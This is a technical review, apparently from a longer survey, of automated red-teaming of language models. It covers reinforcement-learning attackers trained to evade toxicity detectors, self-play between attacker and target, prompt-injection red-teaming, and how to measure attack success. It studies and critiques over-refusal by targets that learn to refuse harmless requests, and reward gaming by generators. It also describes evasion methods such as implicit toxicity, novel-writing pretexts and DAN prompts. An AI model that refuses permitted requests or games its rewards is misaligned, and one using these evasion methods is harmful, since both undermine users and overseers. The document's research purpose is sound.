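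The most relevant baseline is the same detector trained on the seed data alone. Deng and colleagues show substantial gains over this baseline after one round in French, Spanish and German. However, the generator writes the first round's texts before its first update, so reinforcement learning cannot have caused those gains. Selecting mislabeled texts or adding more text in the right languages may have helped. Before any rounds of the game between generator and detector, adding real French data to English data had raised the score on a French test from 51.3 to 65.2. A fair test of the game would include a detector trained on the same amount of text from a generator that is never updated.

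*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies the same idea to invented facts. The detector soon stopped learning much from the texts of a single round, so the generator and detector had to keep taking turns.

### Toxicity without toxic words

An older experiment had already trained a generator against toxicity classifiers. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, were interested in implicit toxicity, meaning abuse conveyed through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation rather than swear words. They trained LLaMA 13B with PPO on the reward

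R(x, y) − αP(toxic | x, y),

where x is a user's message, y is the generator's reply, and P is an existing classifier's probability that the reply is toxic. R comes from a reward model that prefers implicit toxicity to both open abuse and harmless text. The usual KL penalty applies too.

Three people labeled each reply. The attack success rate here is the share of the replies people labeled toxic that a classifier passed as harmless. The table shows the average rate over five classifiers. Its last column is the product of the first two, which gives the share of all replies that were toxic and missed.

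| Generator | Toxic according to people | Missed by classifiers | Toxic and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 54.0% | 76.7% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 58.8% | 86.6% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning without R | 20.9% | 86.3% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning helped, though the supervised generator already evaded most classifiers. The success rate can be misleading because it excludes harmless replies. In the last row, the generator trained without R wrote mostly harmless text, yet its success rate barely changed.

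The researchers then trained a new classifier on an existing dataset of provocative conversations plus 4,000 toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the trained generator. Its recall on the generator's text was 78.7%, compared with 9.8% for a classifier trained on the older dataset alone. Without the generator's 2,000 replies, recall was still 71.6%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from text GPT-3.5 had written on request, with no reinforcement learning.

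Wen and colleagues report only recall for the new classifier. All 4,000 added replies were toxic, so the classifier may have learned partly to flag the polished style of a language model. Its false alarm rate on harmless chatbot replies would have shown whether it had.

### Harmless text with a toxic label

The generator that lost R showed the central weakness of these games, which is that when the reward is for text the detector classifies as safe, the easiest solution is to write safe text. In DuoGuard's formula, harmless text can earn more than toxic text. If the seed is toxic and the generator writes a recipe that the detector rates 1% likely to be toxic, the reward is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a subtle insult rated 20% likely to be toxic.

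*Harder to Defend* (2026) found the same problem in Chinese text. When its generator was trained only to evade a detector, people judged 9.6% of the outputs toxic. Many of the rest were irrelevant or barely made sense. The full method adds a reward for readable text that keeps its harmful intent.

Retraining on such text damages the detector. The detector that minimizes DuoGuard's objective gives each label a probability equal to the share of times the generator wrote the text under that label. If the generator writes a recipe 90 times under the toxic label and 10 times under the safe one, this detector gives the recipe a 90% probability of being toxic. The convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the labels as given.

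Random mistakes in the labels are much less harmful. When Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the small guard's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. But a generator's mistakes cluster where the reward is highest instead of occurring at random.

The systems rely on different checks:

| System | Source of the label | Check |
|---|---|---|
| RSafe and GSPR | Existing datasets | None during training, but the guards write no new texts to mislabel |
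| DuoGuard | The seed text | The generator's original, untrained version rates each new text for harm from 1 to 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-3.5's labels, through the reward model | Three people label the replies used for evaluation |
| *Harder to Defend* | The generator's toxic goal | A quality reward during training, then human annotators |

DuoGuard keeps a text only if its rating is at least 3 for a toxic seed or at most 2 for a safe one. A text that the detector misclassifies but that fails this check never counts as a preferred example for the generator. This blocks the recipe trick as long as the rating is correct. Suppose the detector misclassifies 100 texts labeled toxic, and only 20 are really toxic. A rater that accepts 90% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones keeps 18 toxic texts and 8 harmless ones, so 31% of the new "toxic" examples are still mislabeled. Further training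 pushes the generator toward texts the rater wrongly accepts, as with any judge that supplies a reward.

GPT-3.5 was not a reliable labeler either. Wen and colleagues' review found that nearly 30% of the replies it marked as non-toxic were implicitly toxic. Even the reliability of human labels is limited by annotator agreement, which was 74% for one of the datasets that RSafe used.

### Misses and false alarms

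Mislabeled training text makes a detector flag more, which can look like progress if the researchers report only recall. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. F1 does count false alarms, but it depends on how common toxic text is. Here is an invented detector before and after retraining:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts caught | 60% | 90% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 1% | 8% |
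| F1 if half the texts are toxic | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| F1 if 1% are toxic | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Missed toxic texts per 10,000, if 1% are toxic | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms per 10,000, if 1% are toxic | 99 | 792 |

Retraining looks like a clear success on a balanced test, but on ordinary traffic it catches 30 more toxic texts while raising 693 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged text, and judging it requires both numbers.

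Detectors can be compared by their recall at a fixed false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, Na's small guard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores were similar. After a model has written out an argument for a verdict, its confidence tends to be near 0 or 1, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing recall at strict thresholds.

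In a 2026 talk listed by SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a practical version of this rule for a classifier of harmful prompts. Automated agents attack the classifier, which is then retrained on the attacks it misses and the legitimate prompts it blocks. A new version ships only if recall does not fall and false alarms stay within a set limit.

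## Training the probing model and the target together

In most of the experiments so far, the target stayed the same while the probing model learned. Developers usually want to fix the failures that testing finds, so they retrain the target on them. Some methods do this repeatedly while the probing model is still training. Papers on these methods usually call the target the defender. Retraining also changes which prompts the probing model searches for, because a prompt earns no reward once it stops drawing a toxic reply.

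In the earlier example, questions about pet peeves, noisy neighbors and bad films earned 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose each retraining lowers the reward for the most common kind of question to 0.05 and leaves the others alone. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that asks all three kinds equally often, the ideal probing model changes like this:

| Target | Pet peeves | Noisy neighbors | Bad films |
|---|---|---|---|
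| Original | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Retrained on pet peeves | 0.05% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Retrained on neighbors too | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The probing model is narrow at every stage, but a tester who keeps the prompts from all three stages ends up with every kind.

In practice, a target that learns to refuse questions about pet peeves may still fail on a reworded version, or may start refusing questions about bad films too. If it trains only on the latest failures, it may also forget what it learned earlier, and the two models can then cycle through the same attacks and defenses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address forgetting by replaying failures from a pool of past ones. They favor cases on which the target earned low rewards, but still sample the others sometimes.

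Retraining the target also makes success rates hard to compare. A 40% success rate against a target retrained five times is not equivalent to 40% against the original, so testers need a frozen copy of the target to measure progress.

### Retraining in rounds

*Active Attacks* adds retraining to the GFlowNet method, using four small chatbots as targets. The probing model trains for 5,000 steps in all, with a pause after every 1,000:

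1. The trainer gathers every prompt so far whose reply the judge scored as toxic.
2. The target writes a refusal to each of these prompts, under instructions to refuse, and the trainer fine-tunes it on the results.
3. The trainer resets the probing model to its starting weights and empties its store of past prompts.

This happens four times, so five probing models are trained in turn, each against a harder target than the one before. A final probing model then learns by supervised training on the prompts all five collected.

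Restarting the probing model from a fresh copy undoes the narrowing of its questions. At the end of the first stage in the example, one in 500 of the probing model's questions is about bad films, compared with one in three from a fresh copy.

To compare methods, the researchers fine-tuned a new copy of each target on 1,024 prompts from one method, then attacked that copy with prompts from six methods. The table gives the average share of prompts that the four targets withstood. Every method trained by reinforcement learning had the same number of queries.

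| Target fine-tuned on prompts from | Against fixed-target GFlowNet | Against *Active Attacks* | Against all six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 60.8% | 51.5% | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet, fixed target | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet, retrained target | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract describes the gain as a rise from 0.07% to 31.28%, which is easy to misread. Both numbers come from cross-testing the smallest target, Qwen2.5 1.5B. This model still failed on 31.28% of the *Active Attacks* prompts after fine-tuning on the fixed-target prompts, but on only 0.07% of the fixed-target prompts after fine-tuning on the *Active Attacks* ones. Across all four targets, the corresponding figures are 28% and 0.2%.

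That is still good evidence of wider coverage, and retraining added only 78 minutes to a run of 22.5 hours. The gain did not come from stronger individual prompts, since the *Active Attacks* prompts worked slightly less often on the original targets (top row). But the method both retrains the target and restarts the probing model. The researchers did not try restarting the probing model against an unchanged target, which might have found some of the same variety by luck.

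The targets' near-perfect scores may also partly reflect unnecessary refusals. The Llama 3.2 3B target withstood 100% of the prompts from every method in all three runs, but a target that refused everything would do the same. The researchers checked that the Qwen target kept its scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests do not measure unnecessary refusals. Some prompts in the collection were harmless. One asks about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge classed as specialized advice. Fine-tuning on that prompt teaches the target to refuse an ordinary medical question.

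### How a target can win by refusing everything

If the target is rewarded only for avoiding toxic replies, it can earn the maximum reward by refusing every prompt, because a refusal is never toxic. The probing model then gets zero reward whatever it writes, so it stops learning as well.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a rival safety method that almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B but also reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

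The usual remedy is to mix in harmless prompts and reward the target for answering them. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this in AdvGRPO, their method for training both models. Half of the goals in each batch for the target are harmful, and the reward for these is 1 minus the probing model's rubric score. For the harmless half, a language model rates the reply from 0 to 10 for relevance (a) and detail (d), and the reward is

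H = a × d / 100.

A target that always refuses scores about 1 on the harmful half and 0 on the harmless half, averaging about 0.5. A target that refuses only the harmful requests, and whose answers to the harmless ones are rated 9 and 8, averages (1 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.86.

The target could also earn reward by confusing the judge. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues give it no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

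### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a single model as both the probing model and the target. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The model receives a seed request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless.
2. The same model, with a different instruction, replies to the rewritten prompt.
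3. A guard model called WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The trainer updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

In each role, the model reasons before it answers, and the other role sees only the answer. The trainer also feeds half of the seed requests to the target role unchanged, so that role keeps training on plain requests.

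The core of the reward is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one role gains, the other loses. One part depends on whether the reply is harmful, and the other on whether the target was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth 1 point, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Reply | Target role | Probing role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | 0 | 0 |
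| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

If every prompt were harmful, a target that always refused would get the full 2 points. With half the prompts harmless, it averages 1. The last two rows show a weakness of equal weights. The target loses no more points for insulting a user who asked an innocent question than for refusing to answer. Giving the harm part more weight would fix this.

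The reward also includes two smaller terms that are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a reward for following the required format, and the probing role earns one for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. Without the second term, the probing role could upset the balance of harmful and harmless prompts that discourages the target from refusing everything.

Because the same weights play both roles and the roles have opposite rewards, the trainer normalizes the advantages separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this critical.

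### What self-play changed

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a probing model against a fixed target. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse by their embedding measure. They also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, while the model trained against a fixed target used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. By the end of training, only about 60% of that model's rewrites kept the intent of the seed.

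This is the best evidence for training the target alongside the probing model, but it covers all the attacks, including those that failed. The probing role succeeded less often as the target role improved, and failed attacks can be varied without being useful. Sharing weights between the roles may also have kept the attacks varied, because a model that has to keep answering ordinary questions is less likely to drift into writing one kind of prompt.

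The researchers also tested how well the target resisted attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B. Lower is better in the first three columns. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest contain disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Training | WildJailbreak failures | WildGuardTest failures | DAN failures | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
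|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 95.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 96.3% |

Both trained versions also had supervised training on ordinary conversations, which preserved the quality of their normal replies. That quality had dropped sharply when the model reasoned before answering and was trained only by reinforcement learning.

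The target trained by self-play did clearly better on two of the three attack tests than the one trained on fixed prompts, and it didn't refuse many more harmless requests. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of self-play, because the fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests, whereas self-play also trained on disguised ones. A fairer baseline would use disguised prompts from a probing model that had stopped learning. Comparing self-play with that baseline would isolate the benefit of having the two roles adapt to each other.

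The abstract's claim of a safety improvement of up to 95% comes from an easier test using plain harmful requests, on which Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, its failure rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a reduction of 68%.

The hidden reasoning helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than Qwen2.5 14B. After self-play without reasoning, Llama answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resemble attacks. With reasoning it answered 85.2%, and adding the supervised training raised this to 93.6%. Qwen answered 94.8%, 95.5% and 96.9% under the same three conditions. Self-play without reasoning also produced the least varied attacks.

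### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of their game, the target replies safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this version, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The target tries to raise the score, and the probing model tries to lower it.

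The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that one prompt still draws an unsafe reply:

1. The probing model could send that prompt every time, for a score of −1. At equilibrium it is already doing as well as it can, so the score must be −1.
2. The target could switch to refusing everything, which always scores at least 0.
3. The target would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof is correct for this version of the game, but its guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it will. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gives a score of at least 0. A target can satisfy the theorem by refusing everything, or by using veiled insults if the reward model cannot recognize them.

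The proof also relies on the target giving one fixed reply to each prompt, but a chatbot samples its replies. For sampled replies, the same argument guarantees only that the average score is at least 0. If a prompt draws an insult scoring −1 one time in ten and a safe reply scoring 0.5 otherwise, its average score is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, which satisfies the guarantee.

The actual training also uses extra reward terms. Liu and colleagues interpret these as limits on what each player may do, including a rule that the target must not refuse harmless requests, and argue that the theorem still holds. But the proof relies on a target that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted target is always safe, which is much closer to assuming the conclusion.

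In experiments, the trained models fell far short of the guarantee. X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several turns, succeeded on 76% of harmful goals against the original Qwen2.5 14B and on 66% after self-play. The training game used only single prompts, so it did not include multi-turn attacks like this one.

### Two models that take turns

AdvGRPO keeps the two models separate. The probing model first trains against a fixed GPT-4.1. It then faces a trainable target, Qwen2.5 7B, and the two models take turns training for ten steps each. The probing model needs the initial training because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Without it, almost every attack soon failed.

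The table compares AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two separate models by preference optimization. All targets are versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | HarmBench failures | WildJailbreak failures | DAN failures | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
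| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B probing model | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B probing model | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted attacks best but refused nearly one in five harmless XSTest requests. AdvGRPO refused far fewer of those but failed more often on WildJailbreak and DAN. The comparison is only approximate, because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the results for the other methods from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report that their own Qwen2.5 7B answers 96.0% of the XSTest requests, compared with 82.8% in the table.

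Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a stronger probing model produces a more robust target. The last two rows fit that conclusion, but they come from one run each. The target trained against the larger model also refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more requests in general.

They suspect that the failures on DAN occurred because the attacks used in training were too narrow. Their probing models mostly presented harmful requests as research for a thriller or crime novel, so the target was rarely trained on anything else. In a separate experiment against a fixed GPT-4.1, they added an entropy bonus. Embedding diversity rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Most of the new variety was superficial, such as replacing the novel with a documentary or a training course. A second method stabilized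 the entropy but left the attacks as uniform as before.

### Does a moving target keep the prompts varied?

That experiment measured diversity only with a fixed target. In the three runs described earlier, Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing while both models were learning. The probing model was Qwen2.5 14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

In each round, the probing model trained twice, each time writing 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful goals. The target then trained once by direct preference optimization, on up to 64 successful attacks paired with refusals. To discourage blanket refusal, it also trained on up to 32 harmless requests, for which the preferred reply was a normal answer.

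Every four rounds, Tava checked the spread of the prompts and their success against the frozen target, which started at 4%, 0% and 0%.

| Round | Spread relative to the start, runs 1 to 3 | Success rate, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

The target had not won by refusing everything, because it refused at most two more of 56 harmless test prompts than before training.

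Tava had set the test for narrowing in advance. The whole 95% confidence interval for the spread had to be below 0.75, success had to be at least ten points above its starting value, and refusals of harmless prompts could rise by no more than five points. All three runs first passed at round 12. Run 1 missed at round 8 only because its interval reached 0.754. A separate rule would have halted any run in which the probing model broke down, but it never applied.

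Tava made the unplanned decision to end at round 12 partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the latest intervals for all three runs were below 0.75. Stopping when the results look favorable makes the intervals too optimistic. The final check used newly sampled prompts, but 47% to 74% of their texts also appeared in the preceding sample, so it was hardly independent.

A bigger limitation is that Tava includes no comparison with a fixed target. The experiment shows that retraining the target did not prevent narrowing, but not whether retraining reduced it. All three runs also used the same 26 test goals, and nobody checked the prompts by hand.

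Self-play preserved variety but this experiment did not, and one likely reason is that Tava's target never caught up with the probing model. Against the current version of the target, the median success rate rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so the probing model's favorite prompts kept earning reward. In contrast, *Active Attacks* retrained its targets on every successful prompt found so far, and the probing role in Self-RedTeam succeeded less often as training went on. Retraining the target can push the search toward new prompts only if it removes the reward for old ones. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as restarts and shared weights. Repeating Tava's runs with heavier retraining of the target would test this explanation.

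### A population of targets

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training against a varied pool of targets, so that the probing model cannot rely on a single weakness. OpenAI did this with *GPT-Red*, in work on prompt injection rather than toxic replies. The company trained the probing model alongside a population of different target models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

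Each training scenario specifies what the probing model controls, such as an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. The probing model receives a reward for causing a valid failure, while the targets receive rewards for resisting the attack and for completing their original task. Like the helpfulness reward in AdvGRPO, the reward for completing the task discourages targets from ignoring every email, which would protect them from injected instructions but make them useless.

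OpenAI then tested the trained probing model on scenarios it had not seen, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The model found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. The announcement does not say how many attempts the model and the testers each made, which matters because a single successful attack is enough for a scenario to count.

OpenAI also used the probing model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of the probing model's direct prompt injections in scenarios kept out of training. This is much better than any result in the toxicity experiments, but it measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data. Other attackers may succeed more often. For example, the probing model that Yin and colleagues trained in stages usually succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, another model in the same family, though in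 a different test.

OpenAI reports that, on its hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. It also reports no decline on tests for unnecessary refusals and lost capabilities, but gives no figures for these tests.

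## What a trained prober's results say about the target

A trained probing model's success rate measures how often its attacks work on a particular target. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05% is one such measurement, and a different probing model could get a very different rate from the same target.

Let f(x) be the chance that the target gives a toxic reply to prompt x. The probing model's success rate, if the judge makes no mistakes, is

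Σ π(x) f(x),

while the rate at which users get toxic replies is

Σ u(x) f(x),

where u(x) is the share of real messages that consist of prompt x. Training raises the first sum by changing π, and u plays no part in it. Suppose questions about pet peeves draw a toxic reply 90% of the time, nothing else ever does, and one user message in 10,000 is about pet peeves. A probing model that has collapsed onto pet peeves has a success rate of 90%, but users get a toxic reply to only 0.009% of their messages. The success rate can also be too low. If the probing model has stopped asking about bad films, it will miss most of the toxic replies that users of a film-review site would see.

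### What each use needs

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding examples to fix | Failures that people have confirmed, sorted into distinct kinds. A success rate of 1% is fine if the failures differ. |
| Comparing two targets | The same goals, query budget, number of tries and held-out judge, and several training runs per target |
| Estimating the risk to users | Prompts sampled from real traffic, or a known frequency for each kind of prompt |
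| Supporting a claim of safety | A search that finds failures in targets known to have them, and prompts that nobody used to fix this target |

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, so testers should first define that probability. The definition has to cover what counts as a success, which goals are of interest, what the attacker may do, and how repeated tries combine into one result. They liken a careless comparison of success rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

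Searching for kinds of prompt that users actually send helps developers estimate risk. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user query instead of individual strings. A developer can multiply a category's frequency in real traffic by its failure rate, which isn't possible for a bizarre string that no user will type.

Different measurements of the same safeguard can disagree a lot. Anvil, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, has its Claude models search for ways past safeguards. One of its tests concerned prompts that extract a model's hidden reasoning, not toxic replies. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for earlier and later versions of the safeguards:

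- When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.
- When Anvil could adapt its attacks, it needed 9,003 requests instead of 2,631 before half its sessions against Opus 5.5 extracted a substantial amount of reasoning.
- In real traffic, the success rate of extraction fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1.

The replay suggests an almost 80-fold improvement, but an attacker who adapts has to work only about three times as hard. Anthropic also changed other protections during this period, so the safeguards tested with Anvil may not explain the whole decline in real traffic.

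### Ten tries at the same goal

In Du and colleagues' transfer test, Atoxia succeeded against GPT-4o mini on 13.5% of first tries. If every try were independent with that chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰ = 76.5%.

Atoxia succeeded at least once in ten tries for 46 of the 104 toxic answers, or 44.2%. If the tries were independent, it would have succeeded for about 80. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The true first-try success rate could be as low as 8%, but even at that rate, ten independent tries would succeed for 57% of the answers.

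The likely reason is that some goals are easy for the prober and others are almost impossible. Suppose the target fails 30% of the time on 45% of the goals and never on the rest. The first-try rate is then 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5%, and the ten-try rate is 43.7%, close to what Du and colleagues measured.

Other patterns fit the same two measurements just as well. If failure rates vary smoothly between goals, following a beta distribution, success within 100 tries could be about 70%, whereas the first pattern never gets above 45%. The two published numbers aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth, so a tester who cares about persistent attackers should measure success at 100 tries rather than extrapolate.

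Similar prompts also tend to succeed or fail together. If the probing model writes ten near-copies of one prompt for a goal, they may all fail even when a different approach would have worked.

The target's sampling temperature affects clustering too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to a model at different temperatures. The average single-try success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more spread out. This spread affects how often repeated tries succeed. Suppose one target always fails on 10% of goals and never on the others, while another fails 10% of the time on every goal. Both have a first-try success rate of 10%, but their ten-try rates are 10% and 65%.

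### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts from a finished probing model and the target handles them all safely. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. The largest value that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.03%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of samples.) The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Across a million such prompts a day, that still allows 300 toxic replies.

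This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those 10,000, not to prompts from users or from another probing model. It also holds only if the judge catches every toxic reply. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

The 10,000 results must also be independent. If they come from 100 prompts for each of 100 goals, and each goal either always fails or never fails, the tester has only 100 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of goals that fail is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than for 10,000 independent results. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) reports one harmful judgment in 663 after retraining a small model, but the judge graded each question three times, so the judgments cover only 221 questions.

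Their experiment also shows why safety claims need to be tested on fresh prompts. An AI agent could test its changes repeatedly on 338 questions, under a rule that refusals of harmless requests must not rise by more than five percentage points. On 337 held-out questions, the version it selected refused harmless requests 25 times out of 348, up from zero. This rise of about seven points broke the rule.

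A clean result may also just mean that the search was weak. For example, Burzyński and colleagues' direct training found almost nothing on requests where their staged training succeeded. A sensible control is to run the same search against a version of the target with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, a clean result on the real target is little evidence that the target is safe.

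### Counting distinct failures

A large number of successes can include only a few distinct kinds. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes a test of this by a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden. The test was on prompt injection, but the same counting problem applies to toxic replies.

The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The last row gives the result for whichever of those three attacks worked best.

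| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks with a success | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Later failures after retraining | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defense than RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith also succeeded on more tasks (about 385, compared with about 187). The researchers suspect that both tools reused a few techniques from task to task. Both tools checked for variety in wording, but RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

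A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be chance, and the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

To count distinct failures, a tester first has to decide what makes two failures the same. For toxicity, a reasonable unit is the combination of what the target did and what set it off, such as insulting the user after a question about its dislikes. The tester can then:

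1. Remove judge errors and prompts that don't work again when resent.
2. Have people or a language model label each remaining failure by its unit, and have a second labeler check a sample.
3. Count the groups for the same number of prompts from each method, since a bigger sample will usually contain more groups.
4. Count how many groups contain only one failure.

The number of groups with only one member helps estimate what the search has yet to find. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly that number divided by the total number of failures. If 1,000 failures fall into 12 groups, three of which have one member, the chance is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If 50 failures fall into 30 groups, 20 of which have one member, it is 40%. The second search is therefore worth continuing. The first is unlikely to find many more kinds, though another probing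 model might.

Comparing two searches gives another estimate of how many attack strategies exist. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks by Anvil and by human testers into 54 strategies. According to 凤凰网, both found 30 of these, only the humans found 18, and only Anvil found 6, so the humans found 48 in all and Anvil found 36. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58, which leaves only about four undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because strategies that are easy for people to find are often easy for Claude too, which increases the overlap. The total also depends on how finely Claude divided the strategies.

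### Comparing two targets fairly

Suppose a tester trains one probing model against target A, one against target B and one against an unrelated third model, then tries each on both targets. The success rates might look like this:

| Probing model trained against | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 60% | 20% |
| Target B | 30% | 50% |
| A third model | 25% | 24% |

A tester who used only the first probing model would conclude that A fails three times as often as B. For an attacker who can practice on the target, the fairer comparison is 60% against 50%, with each target facing the probing model trained against it. For an attacker who has prepared elsewhere, the relevant comparison is the last row, where the two targets are almost equal. All six numbers can be right because they measure different things.

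When two targets are compared, the query budget has to include the queries used to train each prober. If one prober was trained with 100,000 queries and the other with 10,000, the second target may look safer only because its prober had less training. Both targets should also run with the settings that users would get, including the developer's system prompt and the sampling temperature.

Several training runs per target are needed because the result of a single run can depend mostly on chance. Suppose three runs against target A end with success rates of 5%, 65% and 70%, and three against target B end with 38%, 40% and 45%. A tester with one run for each could rank the targets either way. Sampling 10,000 prompts from each probing model would measure its success rate to within about one percentage point, but would not reduce the differences between runs. B has a slightly lower average success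 rate against it, and looks much better in the worst case, since the best attack on B reached 45% and the best on A reached 70%.

The same held-out judge also needs to score both targets, and people need to check a sample of its verdicts on each. Even with a shared judge, the two equally unsafe targets in the earlier example had measured rates of 60% and 46%.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) meets several of these conditions without training a probing model. It tested both models on the same 7,826 harmful goals with four families of automated attack, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Fixed disguises almost never worked, so a comparison using only those would have missed most of the failures. Because the panel reviewed only apparent successes, it could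 remove false alarms but could not find failures that the first judge had missed.

The result of a comparison can also depend on how success is defined. In a cybersecurity test of Anvil, a team of outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model did every step itself, and it found that nine of the 11 had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. This left the experts with two successes, while Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations. Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring what the protected model will do, but it is less suitable for estimating real-world risk, since a real attacker can use a second model too.

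### What transfer shows

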